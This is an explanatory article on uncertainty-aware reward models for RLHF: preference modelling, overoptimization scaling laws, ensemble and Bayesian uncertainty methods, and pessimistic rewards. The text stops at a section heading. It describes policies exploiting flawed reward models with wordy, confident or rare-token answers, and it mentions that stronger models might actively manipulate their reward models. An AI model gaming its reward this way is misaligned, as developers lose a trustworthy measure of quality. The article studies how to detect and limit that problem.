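# Uncertainty-aware reward models that query humans during reinforcement learning training

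## What is an uncertainty-aware reward model, and why would it ask a person?

An uncertainty-aware reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses during training and estimates how reliable each score is. An ordinary reward model returns only the score, which is used in place of human judgement because people cannot read every response. With the reliability estimates, the training system can send doubtful cases to a person and use the model's scores for the rest.

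Uncertainty-aware reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training language models towards qualities that no program can check. When a program can check the output, as is often the case in mathematics and code, developers can reward the model for passing. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that such checks usually capture a narrow notion of quality and leave out helpfulness, safety and tone. A person has to judge those qualities instead.

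### From comparisons to a trained policy

People find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, and RLHF builds on that. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described a landmark version, OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good answers, then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations. The contractors next ranked the model's outputs on some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses earned higher predicted reward. Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a rule for producing responses to prompts. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter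 GPT-3.

A reward model is trained on preference comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and various language models. Someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, and another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The second answer is labelled as better.

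To turn such choices into a numerical score, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring response A to response B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73, so about 73 labellers in 100 should choose A. A difference of 3 gives 0.95, and equal rewards give 0.5. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, and a reward of 7 has no meaning on its own.

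Training adjusts the reward model's parameters so that its scores make the observed labels likely. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if they picked B, so a label the model gave a lower probability changes the parameters more. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

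Policy optimization then searches for responses with high reward while keeping the policy close to a reference model, typically the fine-tuned model from the first step. The usual objective is the average reward minus a KL penalty, which is a constant times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference model. The divergence is zero when both models assign the same probabilities to every response, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. Developers add the penalty because they trust the reward model most on text similar to its training data, which is the kind of text the reference model produces.

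Best-of-n is a simpler way to apply the same pressure. It does not change the policy's parameters, but samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. This is convenient for experiments because researchers can increase the pressure in known steps without any training runs.

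### What goes wrong under optimization

Overoptimization is a rise in the reward model's score while the quality it should measure stalls or falls. In lecture slides on RLHF, Lambert describes a recurring pattern in which the training reward keeps climbing while separate evaluations of the model peak and then decline. The model's responses may be wordy and confident without being more helpful, or may repeat rare tokens that happen to score well.

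Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a way to measure overoptimization. Tracing the curve with human judges would have been expensive because every point needs a large number of labels, so they took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of those labels. They optimized against the small models, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, and tracked how the gold score changed. Later experiments on reward-model uncertainty have largely used this design.

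The two scores diverged. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n, with d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α sets the initial gain and β the later damage, so the peak lies at d = α/2β. For reinforcement learning the fitted curve was d(α − β log d). The team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it at n up to 60,000, where it held. Larger reward models had a smaller β and could take more optimization before the gold score turned.

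Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to a shift in the kind of text that the policy produces. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. Optimization then favours longer and longer answers, until they are much longer than any in the comparisons. At that length, more words no longer help, but the reward model had no labels from which to learn this. This explanation is an interpretation of the curves that the experiment did not test separately, though the team had seen optimized policies write overlong answers in other work. Noise in the reward model cannot explain the fall by itself. If the model's score were true quality plus well-behaved random error, picking high scores would partly mean picking lucky errors, so the gold score would grow more slowly than expected, but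 it would still grow.

At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with the KL penalty as without it, so the penalty helped no more than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. It is consistent with how the penalty works, though, because the penalty measures distance from the reference model regardless of whether the reward is wrong at that distance. An estimate of the reward model's uncertainty could in principle distinguish safe departures from dangerous ones.

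A gold reward model shares its GPT-3 architecture with the reward models it was used to train, so they may all share errors that a human reader would catch. The design also leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues thought their policies, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and they advised caution in extending the curves to stronger systems.

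More labels push the peak outwards, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence, so further optimization stops helping once K exceeds log M. The best gold scores in their best-of-n tests closely tracked √log M, which grows by a factor of only 1.4 when the number of labels increases 500-fold, from the bottom of their range to the top.

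Their theory assumes that someone picks the pairs in advance, without any information about the rewards, and they leave adaptive collection to future work. An uncertainty-aware reward model makes adaptive collection possible. If labels in general help so little, it matters a good deal whether a few well-chosen ones help more.

### Two kinds of doubt

A Bradley-Terry probability of 0.73 doesn't show whether the reward model learned from thousands of similar comparisons or from none. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing methods, defines an uncertainty-aware reward model as one that returns a lower and an upper bound around each reward. In the earlier example, the two responses had rewards of 2 and 1. If each reward is accurate to within 0.3, the intervals do not overlap, and the probability that a labeller prefers A lies between 0.60 and 0.83. If each is accurate only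 to within 0.8, the intervals overlap and the probability could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.93, so A is still the best guess, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

These bounds describe epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little training data. A reward model trained on no legal comparisons would have this kind of uncertainty about two answers on Icelandic tenancy law, and labels from people who know that law would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains no matter how many labels are collected. For example, readers may split evenly over two limericks about the same cat, and asking a thousand more readers would only confirm the split.

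A single predicted probability does not show whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric. Suppose two reward models, trained on the same data from different random starting points, each predict the probability that a labeller will prefer the first response in a pair. For a pair of limericks, both predict 0.5. For a pair of answers about tenancy, one predicts 0.9 and the other 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5 for both pairs, so the total variance of the label is 0.25 for both. The epistemic part of that variance is the variance of the predictions across models, and the aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p) within each model. The limericks have an epistemic part of 0 and an aleatoric part of 0.25, while the tenancy answers have 0.16 and 0.09, so only the tenancy answers are worth much of a labeller's time.

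In practice, the border between noise and what a model can learn depends on the information the model has. Liu and colleagues stress that annotators differ in expertise and values, and that a standard reward model treats them all as one. When two groups consistently disagree, a model without information about who gave each label treats the disagreement as noise, but a model with that information can learn to predict part of it.

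Uncertainty estimates also have to be accurate. Researchers usually test this by measuring calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. When a reward model assigns its preferred response a probability of about 0.8, labellers should agree with that preference in about 80 percent of such comparisons. If they agree in only 70 percent, the model is overconfident by 0.1. The expected calibration error groups predictions into bins by probability and averages the gaps between predicted and observed agreement, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

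A reward model can be well calibrated and still be useless for choosing between responses. One that assigned 0.5 to every pair would be perfectly calibrated, provided each pair is counted in both orders. A calibration result also applies only to the kind of text it was measured on. Liu and colleagues point out that good predictions under the original distribution of responses do not guarantee good behaviour under the distribution that the optimized policy produces.

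### From doubt to a question

When the reward model is uncertain about a response, the training process can ask a person for a label, discount the reward so that the policy gains less from that response, or drop the sample. Only asking gives the reward model new information, though it is slow and costs money. Discounting and dropping are immediate and cost little, but they hold the policy back from unfamiliar responses that may be excellent.

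A training process that asks runs in a loop:

1. **Generate.** The current policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. **Score.** The reward model gives every response a reward and an uncertainty estimate.
3. **Select.** A selection rule picks the comparisons that deserve a label, within whatever budget the developers have set.
4. **Label.** People compare the selected responses and record which one is better.
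5. **Update.** The developers retrain the reward model on the enlarged dataset and train the policy against the new version, and the next round begins.

As early as 2017, Christiano and colleagues used disagreement among several reward models to choose queries. InstructGPT's procedure allowed for repeated rounds of human feedback but didn't use uncertainty to choose the queries. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can keep collecting comparisons on the current best policy and retraining the reward model and the policy, although most of their own comparisons came from the earlier, supervised policies.

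A rough calculation by Gao and colleagues suggests that repetition alone should help. Splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by β·d·log k. The whole gain comes from reducing the β term, which represents damage that they attribute mainly to unfamiliar text. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which they did not test, and that the rounds do not become too short.

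Selecting a query involves two separate decisions. The first is whether to ask a person at all. Overlapping reward intervals are a natural trigger for asking, and if the intervals don't overlap, the system can accept the reward model's choice. The second is which pair to ask about. The system ranks a pool of candidate comparisons with an acquisition rule, a formula for how useful a label on each would be, and takes the top of the list.

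A trigger and a ranking solve different problems. Suppose people can label 50 pairs per round from a pool of 1,000. Early on, intervals might overlap in 900 pairs, and a trigger alone can't determine which 50 to label. Later, they might overlap in only three, but a ranking alone would still select 50 pairs, including 47 that the reward model could have settled without a person.

During reinforcement learning, the reward model is often uncertain about a single response, but a labeller needs two to compare, so the system must choose a second. Liu and colleagues show that, under the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward, a comparison is informative when the two responses differ strongly in the features the reward model uses and it is hard to predict which one the labeller will prefer. A near-copy of the uncertain response is a poor choice because its features barely differ, and so is an obviously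 terrible answer, because the label is easy to predict.

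## How does a reward model estimate its own uncertainty?

An ordinary reward model doesn't estimate its own uncertainty, so developers have to add a way to do it. Many methods train several models on the same comparisons and measure how much their scores differ. Others train one model and calculate how much its parameters could change while still fitting the labels. Both approaches estimate epistemic uncertainty. Some reward models instead learn to predict how widely human ratings vary, which is aleatoric uncertainty.

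Most methods produce a reward r and an uncertainty u for each response, which give the bounds r − c·u and r + c·u. Developers choose the constant c, so the width of an interval depends on that choice as well as on the data. *RewardUQ* sets c to 2 for two of the methods and to 0.5 for another.

### Disagreement between models

The most direct method is to train several reward models separately, usually from the same pretrained model but with different random seeds. Every model scores each response. The mean of the scores serves as the reward and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. The models should give similar scores to a kind of response if the training comparisons contain plenty of evidence about it. When there is little evidence, each score depends more on the model's random starting weights and the order of its training data, so the scores spread out.

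An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times the compute and memory of one. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) tested a version that uses less compute and memory. It compared three separate reward models, each with 1.3 billion parameters, to a single model of that size with three output heads. A head is the small final part of the network, which turns the embedding (a vector that represents the prompt and response) into a score. In both versions, the policy received the lowest of the three scores as its reward. The two versions led to similar gold scores, and the three-headed model needed one pass through the training data, while each separate model had three passes.

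That test measured how well the lowest score works as a reward, which is only indirect evidence about the uncertainty estimates. Other results are less favourable to heads. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison in which ensembles that differed only in the last layer brought limited improvement. Ahmed and colleagues trained the network underneath the heads as well as the heads themselves, which may explain part of the difference.

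Extra heads add little computation because the large network runs only once per response, however many heads use its output. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units, on a frozen language model. Heads with the same inputs and labels may all converge on the same function. To prevent this, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) and *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) add a penalty for moving a head's weights away from their random starting values. The weights then move only where the labels provide enough evidence to outweigh the penalty, and the heads keep their initial differences elsewhere.

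In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) use fixed random networks to keep the ensemble members' scores from becoming too similar. Their reward model has 9 billion parameters, one main head and an ensemble of 100 members. Each member combines a small "prior" network, whose random weights never change, with a larger trainable network. The trainable network learns to offset the random one on responses like those in the training data, but not on unfamiliar responses, so the members' scores still differ there. Only the main head's training changes the shared language model. The team reports that the ensemble adds well under 5 percent to the parameter count. They used it to choose which responses to compare, and needed far fewer labels.

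Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets ensemble members differ throughout the network. It freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. The LoRA ensemble in *RewardUQ* has eight sets of these corrections, called adapters, each with its own linear head. Each adapter changes the embedding, so members can pick up different features of a response. The system stores the large network once but has to run it eight times for every response. Yang and colleagues report a criticism that the members of ordinary LoRA ensembles turn out too similar, which led one group to add a training penalty that encourages diversity.

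Dropout at scoring time produces an ensemble from a single trained model. The system sets a random selection of the embedding's numbers to zero, computes the reward, and repeats this with new selections. The standard deviation of these rewards is the uncertainty estimate. *RewardUQ* repeats the calculation 20 times, with dropout rates between 1 and 10 percent, on a model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. Its implicit reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference model, so scoring requires both models. Dropout is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, but the standard deviation also depends on the dropout rate, which developers choose.

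### One model with a range of plausible weights

A Bayesian linear head gives an uncertainty estimate without an ensemble. The language model is frozen, and a linear head computes the reward as r = θᵀz, where z is the embedding of a prompt and response and θ is a vector of weights with one weight per feature. Training finds the most probable θ. The uncertainty of a response's reward is then

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

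with

H = λI + Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

The sum runs over all labelled comparisons, where z⁺ is the embedding of the preferred response and z⁻ is the embedding of the other. Each comparison adds to H in the direction in which the two embeddings differ. The factor w is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted preference probability, so comparisons with p near 1/2 count most. I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the prior assumption that the weights are near zero, which determines the uncertainty before any labels are collected. The superscript T turns a column vector into a row. Because H is inverted, u is large for responses whose features rarely differed between the two responses in a labelled comparison.

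Suppose an embedding has two features, λ is 1, and w is 1 for every comparison. People have labelled 99 comparisons in which the responses differed by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. H then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A response with z = (1, 0) has an uncertainty of √(1/100), or 0.1, while one with z = (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1. Three more labels on pairs that differ by 1 in only the second feature would raise the second diagonal entry to 4 and lower the second response's uncertainty to 0.5.

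*RewardUQ* also leaves out w, so the whole sum doesn't have to be recomputed whenever θ changes. Without w, the uncertainty depends on which pairs people labelled but not on what they chose. Scoring takes little more compute than with an ordinary reward model. But because the method relies on the frozen embedding, a correct and an incorrect answer with almost the same embedding get almost the same reward and uncertainty.

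The formula comes from the Laplace approximation, which replaces the true distribution of plausible weights with a bell curve centred on the most probable ones. H measures how steeply the training loss rises as the weights move away from that centre. A steeper rise makes the curve narrower, because fewer values of the weights fit the data about equally well.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) extended the approximation from the last layer to LoRA adapters in every layer. Developers apply it after ordinary training without changing the trained weights. Adapters make the calculation smaller, but the roughly 6 million adapter parameters in that work would still require a curvature matrix with 36 trillion entries. The method therefore replaces the exact curvature with the Fisher information, an approximation that uses gradients of the model's predictions. As *Bayesian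 Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains, it also treats each layer separately and stores that layer's curvature as a combination of two smaller matrices.

Yang and colleagues applied the method to a reward model. For each response, they computed the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter parameters, which measures how much a small change in each parameter would alter the reward. They then combined that gradient with the range of plausible parameter values to get the variance of the reward. Scoring a response therefore requires roughly one gradient calculation instead of several scoring passes.

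Yang and colleagues followed the experimental design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, a 70-million-parameter reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They sampled 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and selected among them by best-of-n. With the ordinary reward, the gold score began to fall at large n. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or variance from the reward improved the gold score considerably. This penalty also grew with n, as one would expect if harder selection picks out less familiar responses. These results cover best-of-n with a very small reward model, and the researchers did not report testing the penalty in reinforcement learning.

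*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) represents the reward as a probability distribution and updates it from a few example preferences in the model's input, so the model doesn't need retraining when preferences change.

### Predicting how much ratings vary

The methods above assume that each response has one true reward, which the model has not learned precisely. People can also rate the same response differently, and a reward model can learn to predict that variation. It usually needs absolute ratings, such as a helpfulness score from 0 to 4, because a comparison records only which response the rater preferred.

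In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained a head that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of several attributes, including helpfulness and coherence. They estimated aleatoric uncertainty as the sum of the variances, which takes a single scoring pass. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they trained three such models and took the largest gap between the models' rewards.

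Lou and colleagues tried two training losses, and the choice affects what the predicted standard deviation s means. The first loss draws a score at random from the predicted distribution and penalizes its squared distance from the human rating R. On average, this equals (μ − R)² + s², where μ is the predicted mean. It is lowest when s is zero, so it trains the model to predict no variation. The second loss is the negative log-likelihood, which for each rating is log s + (R − μ)²/(2s²) plus a constant. It is lowest when s matches the typical size of the error. When training started from one strong reward model, the first loss led to a higher score on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference comparisons (92.9 versus 91.7). Lou and colleagues still used the second loss for their uncertainty experiments because it gave better uncertainty estimates.

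Arithmetic questions served as a stand-in for unfamiliar text. Both the predicted variance and the gaps between the three models were larger on these questions than on ordinary ones. On 2,000 held-out prompts, removing the most uncertain cases made the remaining rewards more accurate. With GPT-4 as the judge, a policy trained by reinforcement learning that ignored uncertainty beat its starting model in 60.2 percent of comparisons. Penalizing responses whose uncertainty passed a limit raised the win rate, and the loosest of the three limits worked best.

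Predicted variance helped with unfamiliar text, which is a little surprising. The training loss trains the head to predict how much ratings vary on responses in the training data, but doesn't require it to predict high variance elsewhere. Arithmetic is also only one kind of unfamiliar text, and the team picked it because language models were known to handle it badly.

Predicted quantiles can reveal whether ratings split into two groups, which a mean and standard deviation cannot. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) predicts 19 quantiles, from the 5th percentile to the 95th, for each of 19 attributes. If half the readers would rate a joke near 0 and half near 1, the lower quantiles should cluster near 0 and the upper ones near 1. Each quantile has its own linear layer on a frozen 8-billion-parameter model. Another small network uses the prompt to set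 each attribute's weight in the final distribution.

The layers learn different quantiles because their losses weight underestimates and overestimates differently. For the 90th percentile, predicting 1 point too low adds 0.9 to the loss, and predicting 1 point too high adds 0.1. The average loss is lowest when 90 percent of the ratings fall below the prediction.

Dorka says the method models aleatoric uncertainty. It scored 91.2 on RewardBench, slightly above the 90.8 of a similar model that predicted one value per attribute. He also trained a policy with a reward that puts extra weight on the low quantiles. Its responses had higher low quantiles than those of a policy trained on the average reward, and a similar average. However, Dorka used the same reward model to train both policies and to measure the improvement, so the result doesn't show that people would have found fewer terrible responses.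 Dorka also notes that preference datasets usually keep only a majority vote, which limits what a model can learn about disagreements between people.

### Distance from the training data

A spectral-normalized Gaussian process (SNGP) estimates epistemic uncertainty from how far an input lies from the training data. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses an SNGP in a model that reads a prompt and two responses together and predicts the difference in their rewards.

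SNGP changes the network in two places. Spectral normalization limits how much certain layers can stretch their inputs, which helps keep the distances between embeddings representative of how different the inputs are. Without it, a network might place an unfamiliar input right next to familiar ones. The final layer then passes the embedding h through a large set of fixed random cosine functions, producing a vector φ(h). Nearby embeddings produce similar vectors, while distant embeddings produce almost unrelated ones. A linear head on φ(h) computes the predicted reward difference g.

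After training, one more pass through the data builds a matrix Σ, much as the Bayesian linear head builds H⁻¹. The uncertainty is

u = √(1 + k·φ(h)ᵀ Σ φ(h))

where k is a scaling constant. It is close to 1 near the training data and rises with distance from it. The model then divides g by u. For instance, a predicted difference of 2 corresponds to a preference probability of 0.88 when u is 1, but only 0.73 when u is 2. So g represents how evenly matched the responses are, which is the aleatoric part, and u represents the lack of relevant training data.

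When Xu and colleagues sorted benchmark comparisons by u, the model's accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. Uncertainty was also higher on two benchmarks than on the model's training dataset. They used u to decide when a stronger AI judge should take over. The method needs one model and one pass per pair, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of responses. Comparing every pair of eight responses takes 28 passes, whereas a reward model that scores responses one at a time needs eight.

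### Scores that differ without disagreement

Because comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, all of a model's scores for a prompt can shift by a constant without changing any predicted preference. Two members of an ensemble can therefore give very different scores while agreeing about every preference. Consider two reward models that score responses A and B to two different prompts:

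| Prompt | Model 1: A, B | Model 2: A, B | Standard deviation of A's score | Probability of preferring A, by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenancy question | 2, 1 | 12, 11 | 7.1 | 0.73 and 0.73 |
| Recipe request | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0.7 | 0.73 and 0.27 |

The spread of the scores makes the tenancy question look ten times as uncertain as the recipe request, but the models all agree on which tenancy answer is better and disagree only about the recipes. A system that asked a person to label the pair with the widest spread would therefore choose the tenancy pair, even though a label on the recipe pair would be more useful.

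Taking the lowest score in an ensemble has a similar weakness. If one member scores everything ten points lower than the others do, it will supply the minimum almost every time, and the ensemble will act like a single model. More training data does not solve the problem because, as Xu and colleagues point out, even unlimited comparisons would leave the constant for each prompt undetermined.

One remedy is to centre the rewards around zero. For each training comparison, *RewardUQ* adds a penalty proportional to (r⁺ + r⁻)², where r⁺ is the reward of the preferred response and r⁻ that of the other. Scores of 12 and 11 incur a penalty proportional to 529, while scores of 0.5 and −0.5 incur none, though both pairs give the same preference probability of 0.73. *RewardUQ* describes this step as crucial and often overlooked, but in its search for the best settings, a penalty of zero worked best for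 some base models. The penalty applies only to training prompts, so the scores may still drift apart on new ones.

The other remedy is to measure uncertainty about differences in reward. Xu and colleagues do this by training on pairs from the start. An ensemble that scores responses separately can also do this if each member first turns its two scores into a preference probability. Asghari and colleagues use the variance of those probabilities, which is zero for the tenancy question because each model's constant cancels.

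With a Bayesian linear head, too, the uncertainty of a comparison should be computed from the difference between the two responses' embeddings. In the earlier example with two features, response A with z = (1, 2) and response B with z = (0, 2) each have a reward uncertainty of about 2, nearly all of it from the second feature. The responses have the same value for that feature, so it cannot affect which is better. Applying the formula to the difference between the embeddings, (1, 0), gives an uncertainty of only 0.1. *RewardUQ* computes its bounds on a preference from the two rewards' separate intervals, so these bounds can be much wider than the evidence about the comparison warrants.

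Absolute ratings avoid the problem because they fix the zero point of the scale, but Xu and colleagues note that good ratings are less widely available than comparisons. Measuring differences also has a drawback, because the uncertainty then applies to a pair of responses rather than to a single one. That is enough for training algorithms that compare several responses to the same prompt, because they use only how much better or worse each response is than the others.

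### Which method works best?

*RewardUQ* compared four of these methods under the same conditions: small heads on a frozen network, LoRA ensembles, dropout on a DPO model and the Bayesian linear head. The team started from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from Qwen3 reward models with up to 8 billion parameters that other developers had trained on about 26 million preference pairs. LoRA ensembles and dropout needed more computation, so the team tested them only up to 4 billion parameters. The team trained the models on three datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and evaluated them on RewardBench.

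To rank the methods, the team counted a prediction as confident if the two reward intervals did not overlap. The ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident errors:

score = CT/(T + αF) − CF/(F + αT)

T and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF are how many of each were confident. With α = 0, the score depends only on how confidence differs between correct and incorrect predictions, regardless of overall accuracy. With α = 1, it is the share of confident correct predictions minus the share of confident errors. The team chose α = 0.2 as a compromise.

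For example, suppose a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right and is confident in 40 of those correct answers and 4 of its 20 errors. Its score is 40/84 − 4/36, or 0.37. A model with the same accuracy but intervals so narrow that they never overlap would be confident in every answer and score 80/84 − 20/36, or 0.40. A model that never signals doubt can therefore rank above one that is confident in half its correct answers and only a fifth of its errors. *RewardUQ* excluded poorly calibrated settings of a method before ranking the rest, but a model with accurate probabilities could pass that check with very narrow intervals. The paper acknowledges that the score involves trade-offs that may not suit every use.

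The Bayesian linear head scored best in most settings, but small heads did better when the training data came from UltraFeedback, the smallest of the three datasets. The size of the base model and its earlier training mattered more than the method. Both methods that use a frozen network did much better when that network had already been trained as a reward model. When it was a general-purpose language model, they did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout, which can adapt the network itself. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank with size, which the team attributes to overconfidence. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, so their results may understate how well the frozen-network methods, which need less compute, can perform.

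Calibration differed less between methods. In the detailed results for models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the expected calibration error stayed below 0.1. The team also measured the calibration error of the bounds, which is how far the lower bound on a preference probability exceeds the observed frequency. If the lower bound is 0.60 for a group of comparisons and people agree with the prediction in 55 percent of them, the error is 0.05. This error was below 0.01 for these two model sizes and usually below 0.04 across all the experiments, but it rose sharply for small heads on the general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model. Wide intervals make a low error easy to achieve, because a lower bound close to zero can hardly ever be too high.

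The comparison leaves out separately trained ensembles, Laplace approximations over adapters, heads that predict variance or quantiles, and SNGP. The team also deliberately did not test the estimates during reinforcement learning, because many other choices in a training run affect the outcome and would have made the estimates hard to judge. RewardBench consists of fixed responses, so the method that ranks highest on it may not give the most reliable warnings about a policy in training.

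## What should training do with an uncertain reward if no one is asked?

Without a person's label, the training process can lower an uncertain reward, give the response less weight in the policy update, or leave it out. Lowering the reward in proportion to the uncertainty produces a pessimistic reward.

### Combining the scores of an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn an ensemble's scores into a single reward:

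- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score, or worst case
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ is a constant that developers choose

Suppose five reward models score two responses to the same prompt. Response A gets 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0. Response B gets 4 from four of the models and −1 from the fifth. The mean is 2 for A and 3 for B, so a policy trained on the mean learns to favour B. The minimum is 1.9 for A and −1 for B, so a policy trained on the minimum learns to favour A. With the variance penalty, the outcome depends on λ. Coste and colleagues divide the squared deviations by the number of models, which gives a variance of 0.004 for A and 4 for B. B's reward is then 2.6 at λ = 0.1, which is higher than A's, and 1 at λ = 0.5, which is lower than A's.

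The right choice depends on why the fifth model's score differs from the others. If the fifth score is wrong, B is the better response and taking the minimum rejects it. But the other four models may all score long answers too highly, and B may be a long, empty answer that only the fifth model scores correctly. Taking the minimum protects the policy as long as at least one model does not overrate a response, but it also gives a good response a low score if even one model underrates it.

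### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a single expression for the pessimistic reward:

−β log E[e^(−r/β)]

Here r is the uncertain reward, and E is the average over its possible values, which for an ensemble are the members' scores. The constant β sets how pessimistic the result is, with smaller values giving lower rewards. (It is unrelated to the β in the overoptimization curves of Gao and colleagues.)

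The derivation imagines an adversary who wants the response to look as bad as possible. At first, every member's score has the same probability, 1/5 in the example. Call this distribution p. The adversary may replace it with any other distribution Q over the same scores, but pays β times the KL divergence between Q and p. The pessimistic reward is the smallest total the adversary can reach:

E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p)

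To find the minimum, let Z be the average of e^(−r/β) under p. Let Q* be the distribution that multiplies each probability in p by e^(−r/β) and divides by Z, so that the probabilities again add up to 1. Rearranging the terms gives

E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p) = β·KL(Q‖Q*) − β log Z

A KL divergence is never negative, so the total is smallest when Q equals Q*. The total is then −β log Z, the formula above.

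For response B at β = 1, the factor e^(−r) is 2.72 for the score of −1 and 0.018 for each score of 4. Q* therefore puts 97 percent of the probability on the fifth model. The average score under Q* is −0.87 and the KL penalty is 1.45, which add up to a pessimistic reward of 0.58.

When β is very large, changing the probabilities costs so much that the adversary leaves them alone, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, changing them becomes free, the adversary puts everything on the lowest score, and the formula gives the minimum. If the possible rewards follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes exactly

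μ − σ²/(2β)

which is the variance-penalized reward with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, the full formula has further terms for skewness and the weight of the tails, and the variance penalty ignores them.

Response B's scores are heavily skewed, so the two versions can differ a lot. Hahami and colleagues estimate the variance by dividing by one less than the number of models, which gives 5 for B and 0.005 for A.

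| β | A, exact formula | B, exact formula | A, Gaussian rule | B, Gaussian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.78 | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.58 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | −0.84 | 1.98 | −22.00 |

At β = 0.1, the Gaussian rule gives B a reward of −22, although no model scored it below −1. A Gaussian has no lowest value, so the rule allows for rewards far below any that the ensemble members predicted. The exact formula always gives a value between the lowest score and β log k above it, where k is the number of members. The two agree closely at β = 1 partly by luck. With a variance of 4, as Coste and colleagues would calculate it, the Gaussian rule would give 1.0 instead of 0.5.

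Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian rule as the default for small ensembles. Five scores are too few to show much about the shape of a distribution, and even the variance estimated from them has a typical error of about 71 percent. This is a good reason not to estimate skewness from five models, but a weaker reason to prefer the Gaussian rule at small β, where the rule multiplies that unreliable variance by a large number.

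Hahami and colleagues also suggest setting β to the constant in the KL penalty, which would remove the need to tune λ. They acknowledge that the two constants serve different purposes, and matching them can produce extreme values. Coste and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.01 and a λ of 0.5 in some of their best runs. Matching β to that KL penalty would make λ equal to 50 and B's reward −247. Hahami and colleagues allow for a separate multiplier that would make these values less extreme, but they did not train any policies, so it is unclear whether their formula works better than a tuned λ. Reversing both signs in the formula gives an optimistic reward, which favours uncertain responses and is more useful for deciding what to label.

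### What pessimism did in the first experiments

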